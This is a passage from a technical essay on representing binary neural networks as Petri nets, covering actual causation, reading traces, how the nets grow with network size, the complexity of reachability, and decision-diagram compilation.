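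Dependence is more informative than firing order. One firing depends on another if it needs a token that the other produced. An unfolding of the net records these dependencies and leaves out the arbitrary order. In this encoding, however, the dependencies follow the network's wiring, which is the same for every input. The output sum takes a token from each hidden neuron in every run, so in this sense the prediction for (−1, +1) depends on Neuron 1 as much as on Neuron 2. Comparing values between runs shows that Neuron 2 was responsible, and a log works equally well for that comparison.

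The Petri net still has advantages over a log. It is an executable model, so it can be used both to generate a trace and to check properties across every input, including properties of intermediate values, such as whether both hidden neurons ever output −1 together. Solvers can check such properties too. Chan and colleagues present their method as a complement to dedicated solvers, which they accept are better at checking input-output properties of large networks.

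Concurrency is probably the better argument for tracing the computation. On a chip without a central clock, a step might begin before its inputs are ready or use a value left over from the previous case. A Petri net of the circuit can reproduce these faults, which cannot occur in a software forward pass, and its trace would show the sequence that led to them. The Newcastle group's tools come from the design of such circuits. For a decision that ordinary software has computed correctly, the trace adds little more than a name for each step.

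Chan and colleagues also hope to use traces to find where two trained networks diverge. They believe constraint-based verifiers cannot express this question, but that claim seems too strong, because a single formula can describe both networks, give them the same input and require different outputs. Any solution will include the hidden values of both networks.

### When no single neuron makes the difference

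Calling Neuron 2 "responsible" assumes some notion of cause. The simplest is the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Neuron 2 passes this test, because forcing its activation back to +1 during the run on (−1, +1) returns the output sum to −2 and the prediction to −1.

The but-for test fails when several neurons do the same job. Suppose that three hidden neurons each copy a single input x, and that the output neuron takes a majority vote by adding their activations and applying Sign. When x changes from −1 to +1, the sum goes from −3 to +3 and the prediction flips. Restoring any one neuron to −1 leaves a sum of +1, so the prediction stays the same and the test finds that none of the three neurons caused it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that finding no effect after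 disabling part of a network is not, on its own, evidence that the part is unimportant.

Comparing traces has the opposite weakness. It would list all three neurons as changed, without indicating that two of them were enough.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" to handle such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave its third version. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. Here the variables are the input, the activations and the prediction. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

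- AC1: X had the values x, and φ happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In Halpern's notation, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where M is the model, u is the background that fixes the actual case, and each arrow sets variables to the given values. W may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test applied to the whole set X.

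In the majority vote, each pair of neurons is a cause. Setting two activations to −1 while the third stays at +1 gives a sum of −1, which reverses the prediction. Changing only one activation does not reverse it. Halpern calls each member of such a set part of a cause. The input x is also a cause, since changing it flips all three neurons.

The two earlier versions of the definition also allow an analyst to give W values that it did not actually have. One can then imagine that Neuron 2 had voted −1, which makes Neuron 1's vote decisive, so each neuron counts as a cause by itself. To distinguish such a cause from one that was decisive all along, Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a degree of responsibility, which Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, explains with elections. If k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change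 before a voter became decisive, that voter's responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

Each winning voter has a responsibility of 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/6 in an 11–0 election. Each neuron in the majority vote has a responsibility of 1/2, and Neuron 2 in the exclusive-or run on (−1, +1) has one of 1.

Applying the definition to the reference run gives a fuller answer than comparing traces. For (−1, −1), both hidden activations are +1. Flipping either would raise the output sum to 0 and change the prediction, so both neurons are causes of the prediction −1. Chan and colleagues' comparison picks out only Neuron 2 because the feature they chose to change acts through it.

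### Causes depend on the model

The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows that adding variables for the mechanism can turn part of a cause into a cause, and encoding the majority vote as a Petri net would have this effect. The net would have a separate place for each possible output sum (−3, −1, +1 and +3). The prediction is +1 if the token arrives in the place for +1 or the place for +3. In the actual run, it arrives in the place for +3, and the place for +1 stays empty.

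If every place is treated as a variable, the 2015 definition allows an analyst to keep the place for +1 empty, as it actually was, while switching Neuron 1 to −1. The vote is then no longer unanimous, so no token arrives in the place for +3, and the place for +1 is held empty. The prediction +1 therefore does not occur, which makes Neuron 1 a cause by itself. A real run would never withhold the token, but the definition permits it. Halpern considers such results a feature, because someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the outcome came about. Even so, two models that are both faithful to the network can give different causes for the same decision. Using a Petri net to determine what caused a prediction therefore requires choosing a definition of causation and justifying the choice of variables.

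The definition itself is also unsettled. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a counterexample by Rosenberg and Glymour in which D brings about X, and either D or X is enough to bring about Y. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, D is a cause of Y, but X is neither a cause nor part of one. A network has this structure if an input reaches the output both directly and through a hidden neuron. Halpern sees no way to prove that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

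Following a path through a trace can also mislead, because dependence does not always carry over from one link to the next. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's ducking depended on the boulder, and surviving depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same pattern occurs in neuron 1 when x₁ is −1. Its sum depends on x₂, and its activation depends on its sum, since a sum of −2 would flip the activation. But x₂ can only move the sum between 0 and +2, so the activation does not depend on x₂.

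Mueller nevertheless sees value in keeping steps that do not affect the output on their own. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had kept only components with a measurable effect on the output. One of these helped the model continue numbered lists, but the resulting diagram did not show how it arose. Mueller traced what fed into it and found detectors of single numbers, then of lists of numbers, then of increasing sequences. A complete trace would include such steps, along with a great many irrelevant ones.

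### Many causes in practice

Overlapping and alternative causes are common in real networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions. For example, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar" to one question about *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected twelve neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This often changed the answer to "Simba", while doing the same to twelve random neurons never did.

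Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve neurons. The whole group reversed the model's preference in 28 combinations of model and question. A single neuron was enough in only eight of these, so in the other 20 the but-for test would have found no cause in the group. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Yavuz based these counts on the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the separate subsets by having the models write out a reply.

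For a different set of questions in the same study, the apparent importance of twelve neurons depended on the values used to replace their activations. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions changed almost nothing. Binary networks avoid this problem because a binary activation has only one other value.

For small problems, it is possible to compute every cause. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) did this for a network's input features in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, using Halpern's 2015 definition. In 68.7% of their cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. In a loan decision, for example, low income and high expenses might each be sufficient for a high-risk rating, and an auditor would want to see both. Their algorithm rules out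 many combinations at once, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially. With a limit of three minutes per problem, the largest problems it solved completely had 28 variables.

Strobel and colleagues also accounted for how the features affect one another. When they ignored this in a case study of a US food-assistance programme, the median number of reported causes more than doubled, and 14.9% of them were spurious. The Petri net encoding could lead to the same error. In verification mode, its loader sets each feature independently, so a comparison could use an input that never occurs in practice.

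### Whether people can use traces

Hardware engineers have long read traces produced by model checkers, programs that search a system's possible behaviour for violations of a specification. When a model checker finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is a trace leading to it. Chockler writes that counterexamples can be so long and complex that engineers need another tool to work out what went wrong. IBM's verification platform RuleBase includes such a tool. It treats the value of each signal in each clock cycle as a variable, looks for the values that caused the failure, and marks them with red dots on the timing diagram. To stay fast, it only approximates the set of causes, though Chockler reports that the result is exact in all but contrived cases. Engineers in this field therefore use the trace to derive an explanation. A similar tool for neural-network traces could mark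 Neuron 2's Sign step and leave Neuron 1's unmarked.

Engineers at Bosch seem to want this kind of help. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 of them for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), and 21 said that inconsistencies in formal specifications were hard to identify. In a second study, 13 engineers who knew formal methods judged a model checker's raw output and then an explanation that highlighted the faulty states and variables. Most found the explanation clearer and quicker to understand. The second study had no control group, and the researchers were testing their own tool, so it is better evidence of what engineers prefer than of how well they diagnose faults.

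Language models can now write such explanations. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that summarises failing hardware traces in prose. Because a summary of an exact trace can still be wrong, its developers judge each one by whether it identifies the right clock cycle, signals and failure mechanism without adding unsupported claims.

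The most direct evidence on whether people understand formal models is less encouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at which times. Each formula restricted the movements of a robot team in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

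Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no significant difference. People tended to approve formulas whether or not they were valid, and they were wrong more often than right about formulas that allowed a loss. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, and reported in their title that the logic was "still tricky".

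A formula about all possible plans is harder to judge than a single run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed another team's data, in which people decided whether a specific trace satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than among their own participants. The comparison is loose because the other team's participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from, but it suggests that people might manage a short Petri net trace fairly well. However, such a trace covers only one input. Covering more inputs requires statements about many runs at once, which Siu and colleagues' participants judged poorly. Chan and colleagues have not yet tested their traces on people.

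### Complete data about a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a larger system that they could record completely. The system was a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple and Atari machines, as it started up three video games. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the state of each one at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

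One of these methods was the but-for test, in which Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game needs, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". It would be a similar mistake to identify Neuron 2 as the neuron for x₂ from one pair of inputs. The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the processor works.

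The study does not show that complete data are useless. Jonas and Kording needed the full wiring to build the simulation, and they analysed the recordings statistically instead of reasoning from the circuit. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a parable by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. A biologist who wants to understand radios takes a hundred of them, removes one part from each and notes the strange noises. An engineer traces the components and draws the circuit diagram, and in Brown's view has then understood the radio. The parable favours the Petri net approach because a Petri net is much like a circuit diagram.

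Engineers can read a radio's diagram because they recognise groups of components, such as an amplifier, that a designer put there for a purpose. They likewise understand the 6502 processor as registers, an instruction decoder and an arithmetic unit. The Petri net's segments, by contrast, multiply, add and apply Sign in every network of this type, whatever it has learned. Dividing a network into parts with more specific roles is a separate task. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, cautions that success at this on toy models does not guarantee success on large ones.

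Some explanations do not involve following a computation. Rabiza discusses a network that has to separate points in the middle of a line from points on either side, using hidden units whose output rises smoothly with their input. A network with one hidden unit cannot do this, whatever its weights, because the unit can stretch or squeeze the line but cannot change the order of the points. Adding a second unit makes the separation possible. A trace of a failed run would contain every value the network computed, but it would not show that a second unit could solve the problem.

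## How the cost grows with the network

Producing a trace requires building a net, and a guarantee about every input also requires a program that can search it. The work of building, running and searching the net grows at very different rates. The net's size depends on the number of weights and on how it adds them up. Running it on one input takes about as many steps as the network has operations. Searching its states one by one becomes infeasible once the network has a few dozen inputs.

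### The size of the net

The training net that Tarraf and colleagues built for XOR has 8,243 places, 12,598 transitions and 71,370 arcs, a total of 92,211 elements for a network with six weights. Each weight has its own floating-point update segment of 13,810 elements, and these six segments make up 90% of the net. The multiplications, sums and activation functions that produce a prediction take only about 300 elements.

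From these sizes, Tarraf and colleagues estimated how large the nets would be for three real datasets: MNIST, a set of spoken keywords and a set of images with two classes. The example has two inputs and two hidden neurons, so they divided 92,211 by 4, which gave about 23,053 elements for one input and one neuron. They then scaled this up to networks with a hidden layer of 128 neurons, one of 256, or both. For MNIST, the estimates range from 2.3 to 5.4 billion elements.

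| Hidden neurons (MNIST) | Weights | Published estimate | Estimate if the divisor is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 101,632 | 2.343 billion | 1.562 billion |
| 256 | 203,264 | 4.686 billion | 3.124 billion |
| 256, then 128 | 234,752 | 5.412 billion | 3.608 billion |

Tarraf and colleagues' estimates grow linearly with the number of weights, though they call this growth a "combinatorial explosion". All nine estimates, for all three datasets, equal 23,053 times the number of weights, apart from rounding. Doubling the hidden layer from 128 to 256 neurons exactly doubles the estimate. The number of weights grows faster than the number of neurons, since each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Making every layer ten times as wide gives about a hundred times as many weights, so the estimate grows roughly with the square of the width, not exponentially.

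The last column of the table corrects the divisor from 4 to 6, which lowers every estimate by a third. The example network has four weights into the hidden neurons and two into the output, and the estimates for the larger networks count both kinds.

A different problem pushes the estimates up. They assume that each weight adds the same number of elements however many inputs a neuron has, and this is not true of the sums. With two inputs, a sum segment needs one transition for each combination of products, or four. With n inputs it would need 2ⁿ, which is out of the question for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The obvious alternative is to add the products one at a time and keep a running total. After k − 1 products the total has k possible values, and the next product has two, so adding it takes 2k transitions. The whole chain needs:

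2 + 4 + 6 + … + 2n = n(n + 1) transitions

For n = 784 this is 615,440 transitions per neuron, or about 79 million for a layer of 128. The published estimate for that network is 320 million transitions, so the sums would add roughly a quarter to that total. The transitions for the sums also grow with the square of the number of inputs, so they would outnumber all the others in a network with much wider layers.

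The net could compute its sums with far fewer transitions if it stored its running totals in binary, as the training net already does with its weights. A full adder, the standard circuit for adding three bits, needs eight transitions, and counting 784 bits takes somewhat fewer than 784 adders, so each neuron would need around 6,000 transitions instead of 615,440. However, a total of 37 would be spread over about ten places instead of appearing as a token in a place labelled 37, so a reader would have to decode it.

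The same arithmetic gives a rough size for an MNIST network in the inference encoding. The multiplications need four transitions per weight, or about 400,000. With chained sums, the total is around 79 million. With binary adders instead, it would be a little over one million. These calculations assume black-and-white pixels and leave out the loader and the step that picks the winning digit. They suggest that a net for inference alone could be hundreds of times smaller than the published estimates, which include training.

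A computer can handle even the larger figures. The smallest MNIST net in the table would have 1.8 billion arcs, which would take up about 15 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The neural network itself has 101,632 binary weights, which fit in 13 kilobytes.

### Running one input

A forward pass through the exclusive-or net takes twelve firings after loading. In the MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons, each weight would require one multiplication and one addition to a running total, and each neuron would apply Sign once. That makes about 203,000 firings after the 784 pixels are loaded. The number of firings is proportional to the number of operations in the network, since each operation has its own firing.

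The amount of computation each firing takes depends on the software. A naive simulator checks every transition for each firing to see which are enabled. With 79 million transitions and 203,000 firings, that means about 16 trillion checks for one image. A better simulator rechecks only the transitions connected to a place that has just gained or lost a token, and there are usually few of these.

Rölke's *Tensorised Simulation of Place/Transition-Petri Nets in PyTorch* tries another way to speed up simulation. Since firing is only addition and subtraction, a program can store many markings as one array and update them together, using the same software that runs neural networks. It could therefore run many inputs side by side. Rölke presents this as a research prototype, not a replacement for established Petri net tools. Storage needs some care, because a full table of places against transitions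 for the training net would have 104 million cells, and at most 71,370 of them would contain an arc.

An engineer who wants to know what happened inside a network of this size on a particular image could plausibly get a complete trace. Its 203,000 steps would be tedious to read, but a program could search them or compare two such traces.

### Searching every state

Checking a claim about all inputs takes far more computation. The 784 binary pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs (about 10²³⁶), and the net also has markings for partly loaded inputs, as the AND-gate net did. Together, these make 3⁷⁸⁴ markings (about 10³⁷⁴) before the first multiplication.

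The exponential growth becomes a problem long before 784 inputs. A computer that runs a million forward passes per second can try every combination of inputs to a 20-input network in about a second, but it needs 13 days for 40 inputs and about 37,000 years for 60. An ordinary program that tried every combination would run into the same limit, so the difficulty isn't specific to Petri nets.

A second kind of growth comes from the way a Petri net represents parallel work. After loading, each hidden neuron in the exclusive-or net can be at one of seven stages: neither product computed, only the first, only the second, both, then the sum, the activation and the weighted output. The two neurons advance independently, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 combinations, and the output sum and the prediction add two more markings. One input therefore leads to 51 markings, although any single run passes through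 only 13 of them. If a network had 128 hidden neurons with just these seven stages each, one input would lead to about 10¹⁰⁸ markings, all belonging to the same calculation with the same result.

The exclusive-or net has a few hundred markings over all four inputs, including those in the loading phase. The checks by Chan and colleagues were quick, but the state space was small enough to list by hand.

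Listing every possible run is much harder for the training net. No program could do it even for exclusive or, which has only four possible inputs. Tarraf and colleagues keep one of each real-valued weight's 32 bits at zero and set the other 31 at random, so six weights have 2¹⁸⁶ possible combinations of starting values, or about 10⁵⁶.

The same growth occurs in other formal models. *FANNet*, a 2019 study of how much noise a network tolerates, reports that the state space can grow exponentially when the inputs are noisy. For instance, if noise can shift each of an input's n values by any of five amounts, there are 5ⁿ noisy versions of that input. *FANNet* therefore uses a model checker based on constraint solving, on the grounds that checkers based on decision diagrams run out of memory sooner.

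### How hard reachability is

These counts rule out listing the states, but a cleverer method might not need to list them. Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg (1995), in *Complexity Results for 1-safe Nets*, proved that reachability for 1-safe nets is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and the known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

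Deciding whether a 1-safe net can reach a given marking takes only modest memory. A net with m places has at most 2ᵐ markings, because each place is either empty or full. Any reachable marking can be reached in fewer than 2ᵐ firings, since a longer route would visit some marking twice and the loop could be removed. An algorithm that guesses which transition to fire next can therefore stop after 2ᵐ steps. It needs to store only the current marking and a step counter, which take about m bits each. For the exclusive-or net, which has 66 places, that is about 132 bits, but the algorithm may run for up to 2⁶⁶ steps, or about 7 × 10¹⁹.

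Cheng and colleagues showed that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE by translating quantified Boolean formulas into nets. These formulas have the form "for every value of x there is a value of y such that …", and deciding whether one is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The net goes through the values of the variables one after another, reusing the same places, and reaches a certain marking only if the formula is true. At most one transition is enabled at any time, so the problem is hard even without parallelism or choice, as long as the net can loop and therefore run for exponentially many steps.

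A forward pass has no loops, which makes it easier to analyse. A net is acyclic if no path along its arcs returns to its starting point. In an acyclic 1-safe net, no place receives two tokens in the same run, even at different times. If one did, the second token's arrival could not depend on the removal of the first, so some run would put both there at once, and the net would not be 1-safe. Every transition therefore fires at most once, so a run has no more steps than the net has transitions.

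The published inference net is not quite acyclic, because its loader starts again after each prediction and its read arcs are small loops. For one pass, though, an engineer can remove the reset transitions and let each multiplication use up its weight token. The complexity then depends on what the question leaves open:

| Kind of net | Deciding reachability | Matching case |
|---|---|---|
| 1-safe | PSPACE-complete | Training, or inference with a repeating loader |
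| 1-safe and acyclic | NP-complete | One forward pass with any input |
| 1-safe and conflict-free | Polynomial time | One forward pass with a given input |

The first two columns come from Cheng and colleagues. In a conflict-free net, no transition can disable another by taking tokens it needs. The full inference net is not conflict-free as written, but when the input and weights are fixed, only one transition in each segment can ever fire, and those transitions form a conflict-free net.

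A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is hard. Whether a network can give a certain wrong answer is such a problem, because one forward pass checks whether a proposed input causes that answer. Showing that no such input exists is harder, because no comparably short proof is known.

Verifying networks with real-valued weights falls in the same complexity class. Their most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The usual verification question is whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions produces an output that meets another. According to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange showed it in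 2021.

The argument for membership in NP treats the network as a large number of simple ones. For any input, each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once someone has guessed which neurons do which, the whole network is a linear function, and a linear program can find a matching input quickly. With h hidden neurons there are up to 2ʰ patterns to guess. The argument for hardness builds a network out of a logical formula. Neurons for the clauses output 1 if their clause is true, and a final neuron outputs 1 only if all clauses do. For n clauses with outputs c₁ to cₙ it computes:

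ReLU(c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1))

Finding an input for which this network outputs 1 means finding values that make the formula true, which is the original NP-complete problem.

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of bits per value, so limited precision does not make it easier. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had earlier shown PSPACE-hardness for quantised networks, also by a translation from quantified Boolean formulas. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity to that paper's richer specification language, which can refer to individual bits, and not to quantisation itself, as some readers had concluded. They also distinguish networks stored at a fixed precision from networks whose precision is set separately. The PSPACE-hardness result applies to the second kind, where a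 short number such as "one million" can stand for a million bits.

These are all worst-case results. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, no method is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier than the worst one of its size. The absence of loops also has a practical drawback. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) describes checking networks written as C programs with ESBMC, a heavily optimised tool, and notes that some of the tool's optimisations do not apply to feed-forward code because it has no loops or recursion.

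### Ignoring the order of independent steps

Model checkers have several ways to handle state explosion. *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), a review, treats memory as the main bottleneck and classifies the methods by how they relieve it, such as compressing states, omitting symmetric ones or dividing the state space into parts. For Petri nets, the most natural method is to avoid exploring every firing order when the order doesn't affect the result.

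Unfoldings achieve this by recording only which firings, called events, depend on which. Ken McMillan introduced the technique in the early 1990s to verify circuits without a central clock, and MPSat, the program that Chan and colleagues use, works on unfoldings. The savings can be very large:

| | Firing orders | Markings | Events in the unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| k independent firings | k! | 2ᵏ | k |
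| 10 independent firings | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Exclusive-or net, one input, after loading | 1,008 | 51 | 12 |

Partial-order reduction uses the same independence during an ordinary search. When several independent transitions are enabled, the program follows one order and skips the others. Cheng and colleagues cite early versions by Antti Valmari and Patrice Godefroid. In the loading phase, for example, ten features that can arrive in any order give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 partly loaded markings. If the program always sets feature 1 first, then feature 2 and so on, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,047.

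A fixed order removes the alternative orders but keeps every complete input. In the example, 1,024 of the 2,047 markings are complete inputs, and each can lead to a different prediction. For 784 pixels, fixing the order reduces 10³⁷⁴ markings to about 10²³⁶, which is still too many to explore in practice.

Unfoldings have the same limit. They treat two firings of the same transition as separate events if their histories differ. In the net by Chan and colleagues, no neuron starts until every feature has a value, so each event in the calculation has the complete input in its history. The unfolding therefore contains a separate copy of the calculation for every possible input. For exclusive or, this gives only 4 copies of 12 events, or 48 in total, but n binary features give 2ⁿ copies. Letting the neurons start earlier would avoid some of this copying, but a sum over n products would still have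 2ⁿ different histories. Unfoldings do remove the growth caused by the different possible orders of independent steps, but an ordinary program never had to deal with that growth.

### Describing many states at once

A symbolic method stores a set of states as a formula or a decision diagram instead of a list, which can take far less space. For example, the 3⁷⁸⁴ partly loaded markings are exactly those in which each pixel has a token in one and only one of three places. A decision diagram for this condition needs five branching points per pixel, or 3,920 in all.

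The diagram is so small because the pixels are independent during loading. Once the Petri net has made its prediction, each marking pairs an input with an output, so a description of all such markings must encode the function the network computes. Whether that function has a compact decision diagram depends on the network and on the order in which the diagram tests variables.

Symmetry sometimes reduces the number of states further. Swapping the exclusive-or network's two inputs and its two hidden neurons leaves the network unchanged, so checking (−1, +1) also settles (+1, −1). Larger networks rarely have this symmetry, because training gives their neurons different weights.

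A more practical option is to analyze only part of the input space. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that the cost depends more on the size of that part than on the size of the network. To test this, the researchers trained larger networks on US census data and restricted the analysis first by age, then by race, type of employer and so on, until it covered 0.009% of the inputs.

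For images, a natural restriction is to vary only a few pixels of one picture. An image of 784 black-and-white pixels has 307,720 variants that differ from it in one or two pixels, and a computer can run the network on all of them. There are 2.4 trillion variants that differ in exactly five pixels. Such a result covers more than a single trace does, but it still applies only to images close to the original.

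### Merging states

If the exact state space is too large, a modeller can build an abstraction, which treats many states as one. Recent work on spiking neural networks shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. A spiking neuron accumulates incoming signals as a potential, which gradually leaks away, and sends out a spike when the potential crosses a threshold. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, model such networks for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of an event over all possible runs. The full state space contains every combination of the neurons' states, and the paper describes verification as intractable "beyond a handful of neurons".

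The abstraction replaces weights between −100 and 100 with whole numbers between −3 and 3, so the potential takes far fewer values and each neuron's state space is about 17 times smaller. These reductions multiply, so five neurons would have about 1.4 million times fewer combined states. But the growth is still exponential. If the abstraction reduced a neuron from 340 states to 20, ten such neurons could still have 20¹⁰ combined states, or about ten trillion.

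The price is accuracy near the threshold. With the coarse weights, an input of weight 80 no longer triggers a neuron whose threshold is 80, because the weight rounds to 2 and the threshold to 3. Two inputs of weight 50 add up to 100 and should not trigger a neuron with a threshold of 120, but each rounds to 2, their sum is 4, and so is the rounded threshold. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such errors occur only within a certain distance of the threshold:

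distance = w_max × m / (2W)

Here w_max is the largest original weight, m is the number of inputs and W is the largest rounded weight. (On the side where the neuron should fire, the margin is larger by w_max / W.) With W = 3 and two inputs, the distance is about 33. They also show that removing all the errors would require a W so large that the abstraction would save nothing.

The abstraction is unreliable near thresholds. That is a reasonable trade-off for their purposes, because they study long-term behaviour, such as whether a neuron eventually falls silent, and they prove that a neuron below its threshold stays silent once its input stops. It is more worrying for explaining individual decisions, which change when some neuron crosses its threshold. In the exclusive-or network, every answer depends on a sum of exactly 0. The abstraction is therefore unreliable in the cases where a person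 is most likely to ask why the network's decision changed.

### Shorter descriptions and automatic construction

Tarraf and colleagues propose to control the size of their nets by sharing parameters, using templates and reusing segments. Every multiplication segment has the same structure, so a file could contain it once, with a list of the places where it occurs. Coloured Petri nets could reduce the size further, because a single transition could handle every multiplication in a layer if its tokens carried the neuron number, the input number and the value. The diagram would then stay the same size however wide the layer became, although the weights would still have to be stored as data.

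Coloured tokens and templates make a Petri net easier to draw, store and maintain, but they do not reduce the number of states. A coloured token with three labels can be in as many conditions as the ordinary tokens it replaces, and a template saves no work in a search if the program has to expand it first. Tarraf and colleagues consider it an open problem to fully automate these techniques for datasets of any size.

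*ANIMATE* already automates construction for Tsetlin machines, but Chan and colleagues have not yet extended it to binary neural networks. In *From Constraints to Causality*, they cite it as evidence that automatic construction can scale to datasets with many features, and they identify reachability analysis as the remaining bottleneck. They expect the computation for reachability analysis to grow much faster than the net, and they do not yet know how large a binary network MPSat can handle. The arithmetic above supports their view of both construction and reachability analysis. Building a net for an MNIST network takes gigabytes, and running it on one image takes a few hundred thousand steps, but the unfolding that MPSat would have to search doubles with every additional pixel.

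## Compiling the network's function into a decision diagram

Many questions about a network depend only on its outputs, such as how many inputs it accepts or whether a certain pixel can ever change the result. A modeller can answer these from the function that maps inputs to outputs, ignoring the steps in between. Knowledge compilation converts this function once, which may take a long time, into a form that makes later questions quick to answer.

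The best-known form is the ordered binary decision diagram. Each decision node tests one input and has an arrow for each of its two values. The tests come in the same order on every path, and every path ends at one of two final nodes, which give the answer. If the answer depends on the remaining inputs in the same way after two different paths, both paths lead to the same node, and this sharing keeps the diagram smaller than a full tree. The exclusive-or network needs three decision nodes, one for x₁ and two for x₂, while its Petri net has 66 places and 60 transitions.

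Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that, for a fixed order of tests, each function has only one such diagram without duplicates or pointless tests. Two networks that compute the same function therefore compile to the same diagram. A program can check whether they are equivalent by comparing the diagrams, but it cannot recover the weights from a diagram. Two of the 64 networks with the shape of the exclusive-or example compute exclusive or (the second has the hidden neurons swapped), as do many larger networks, and all of them compile to the same three-node diagram.

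### One neuron by hand

The method starts with single neurons. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and real-valued weights. The neuron outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

and 0 otherwise. There are only eight cases to work out:

| A, B | Sum if C = 0 | Output | Sum if C = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
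| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2.10 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The neuron activates if C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or if C is 1 and both A and B are 1. This means at least two of the statements "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" must be true. The condition A + B − C ≥ 1 defines the same function, so the exact weights no longer matter.

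A full tree that tests A, then B, then C has seven branching points, but the diagram has four. If A and B are both 0, the answer is 0 without testing C, and if both are 1, it is 1. The two cases where A and B differ share a single node that tests C.

For this neuron, compilation yields the kind of compact description that Lillicrap and Kording asked for, and the description covers every input. A neuron with hundreds of unequal weights may have no such description.

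### How large a neuron's diagram becomes

Once some inputs are set, they affect the rest of the calculation only through the threshold that remains. In the example, setting A to 0 and B to 1 leaves the condition −1.05C ≥ −0.43, while setting A to 1 and B to 0 leaves −1.05C ≥ −0.63. Both conditions hold when C = 0 and fail when C = 1, so the diagram can use one node for both settings.

This kind of sharing puts a general limit on the diagram's size. After i of n inputs, there are at most 2ⁱ different remaining thresholds. The other n − i inputs can produce at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different sums, which a threshold can separate in at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 ways. Each level has no more nodes than the smaller of these two limits, which are nearly equal halfway down the diagram. The total number of nodes is therefore at most a constant multiple of 2^(n/2). With 256 inputs, that still allows about 10³⁸ nodes. Shi and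 colleagues note that compiling an arbitrary neuron is NP-hard, so a much better general limit is unlikely.

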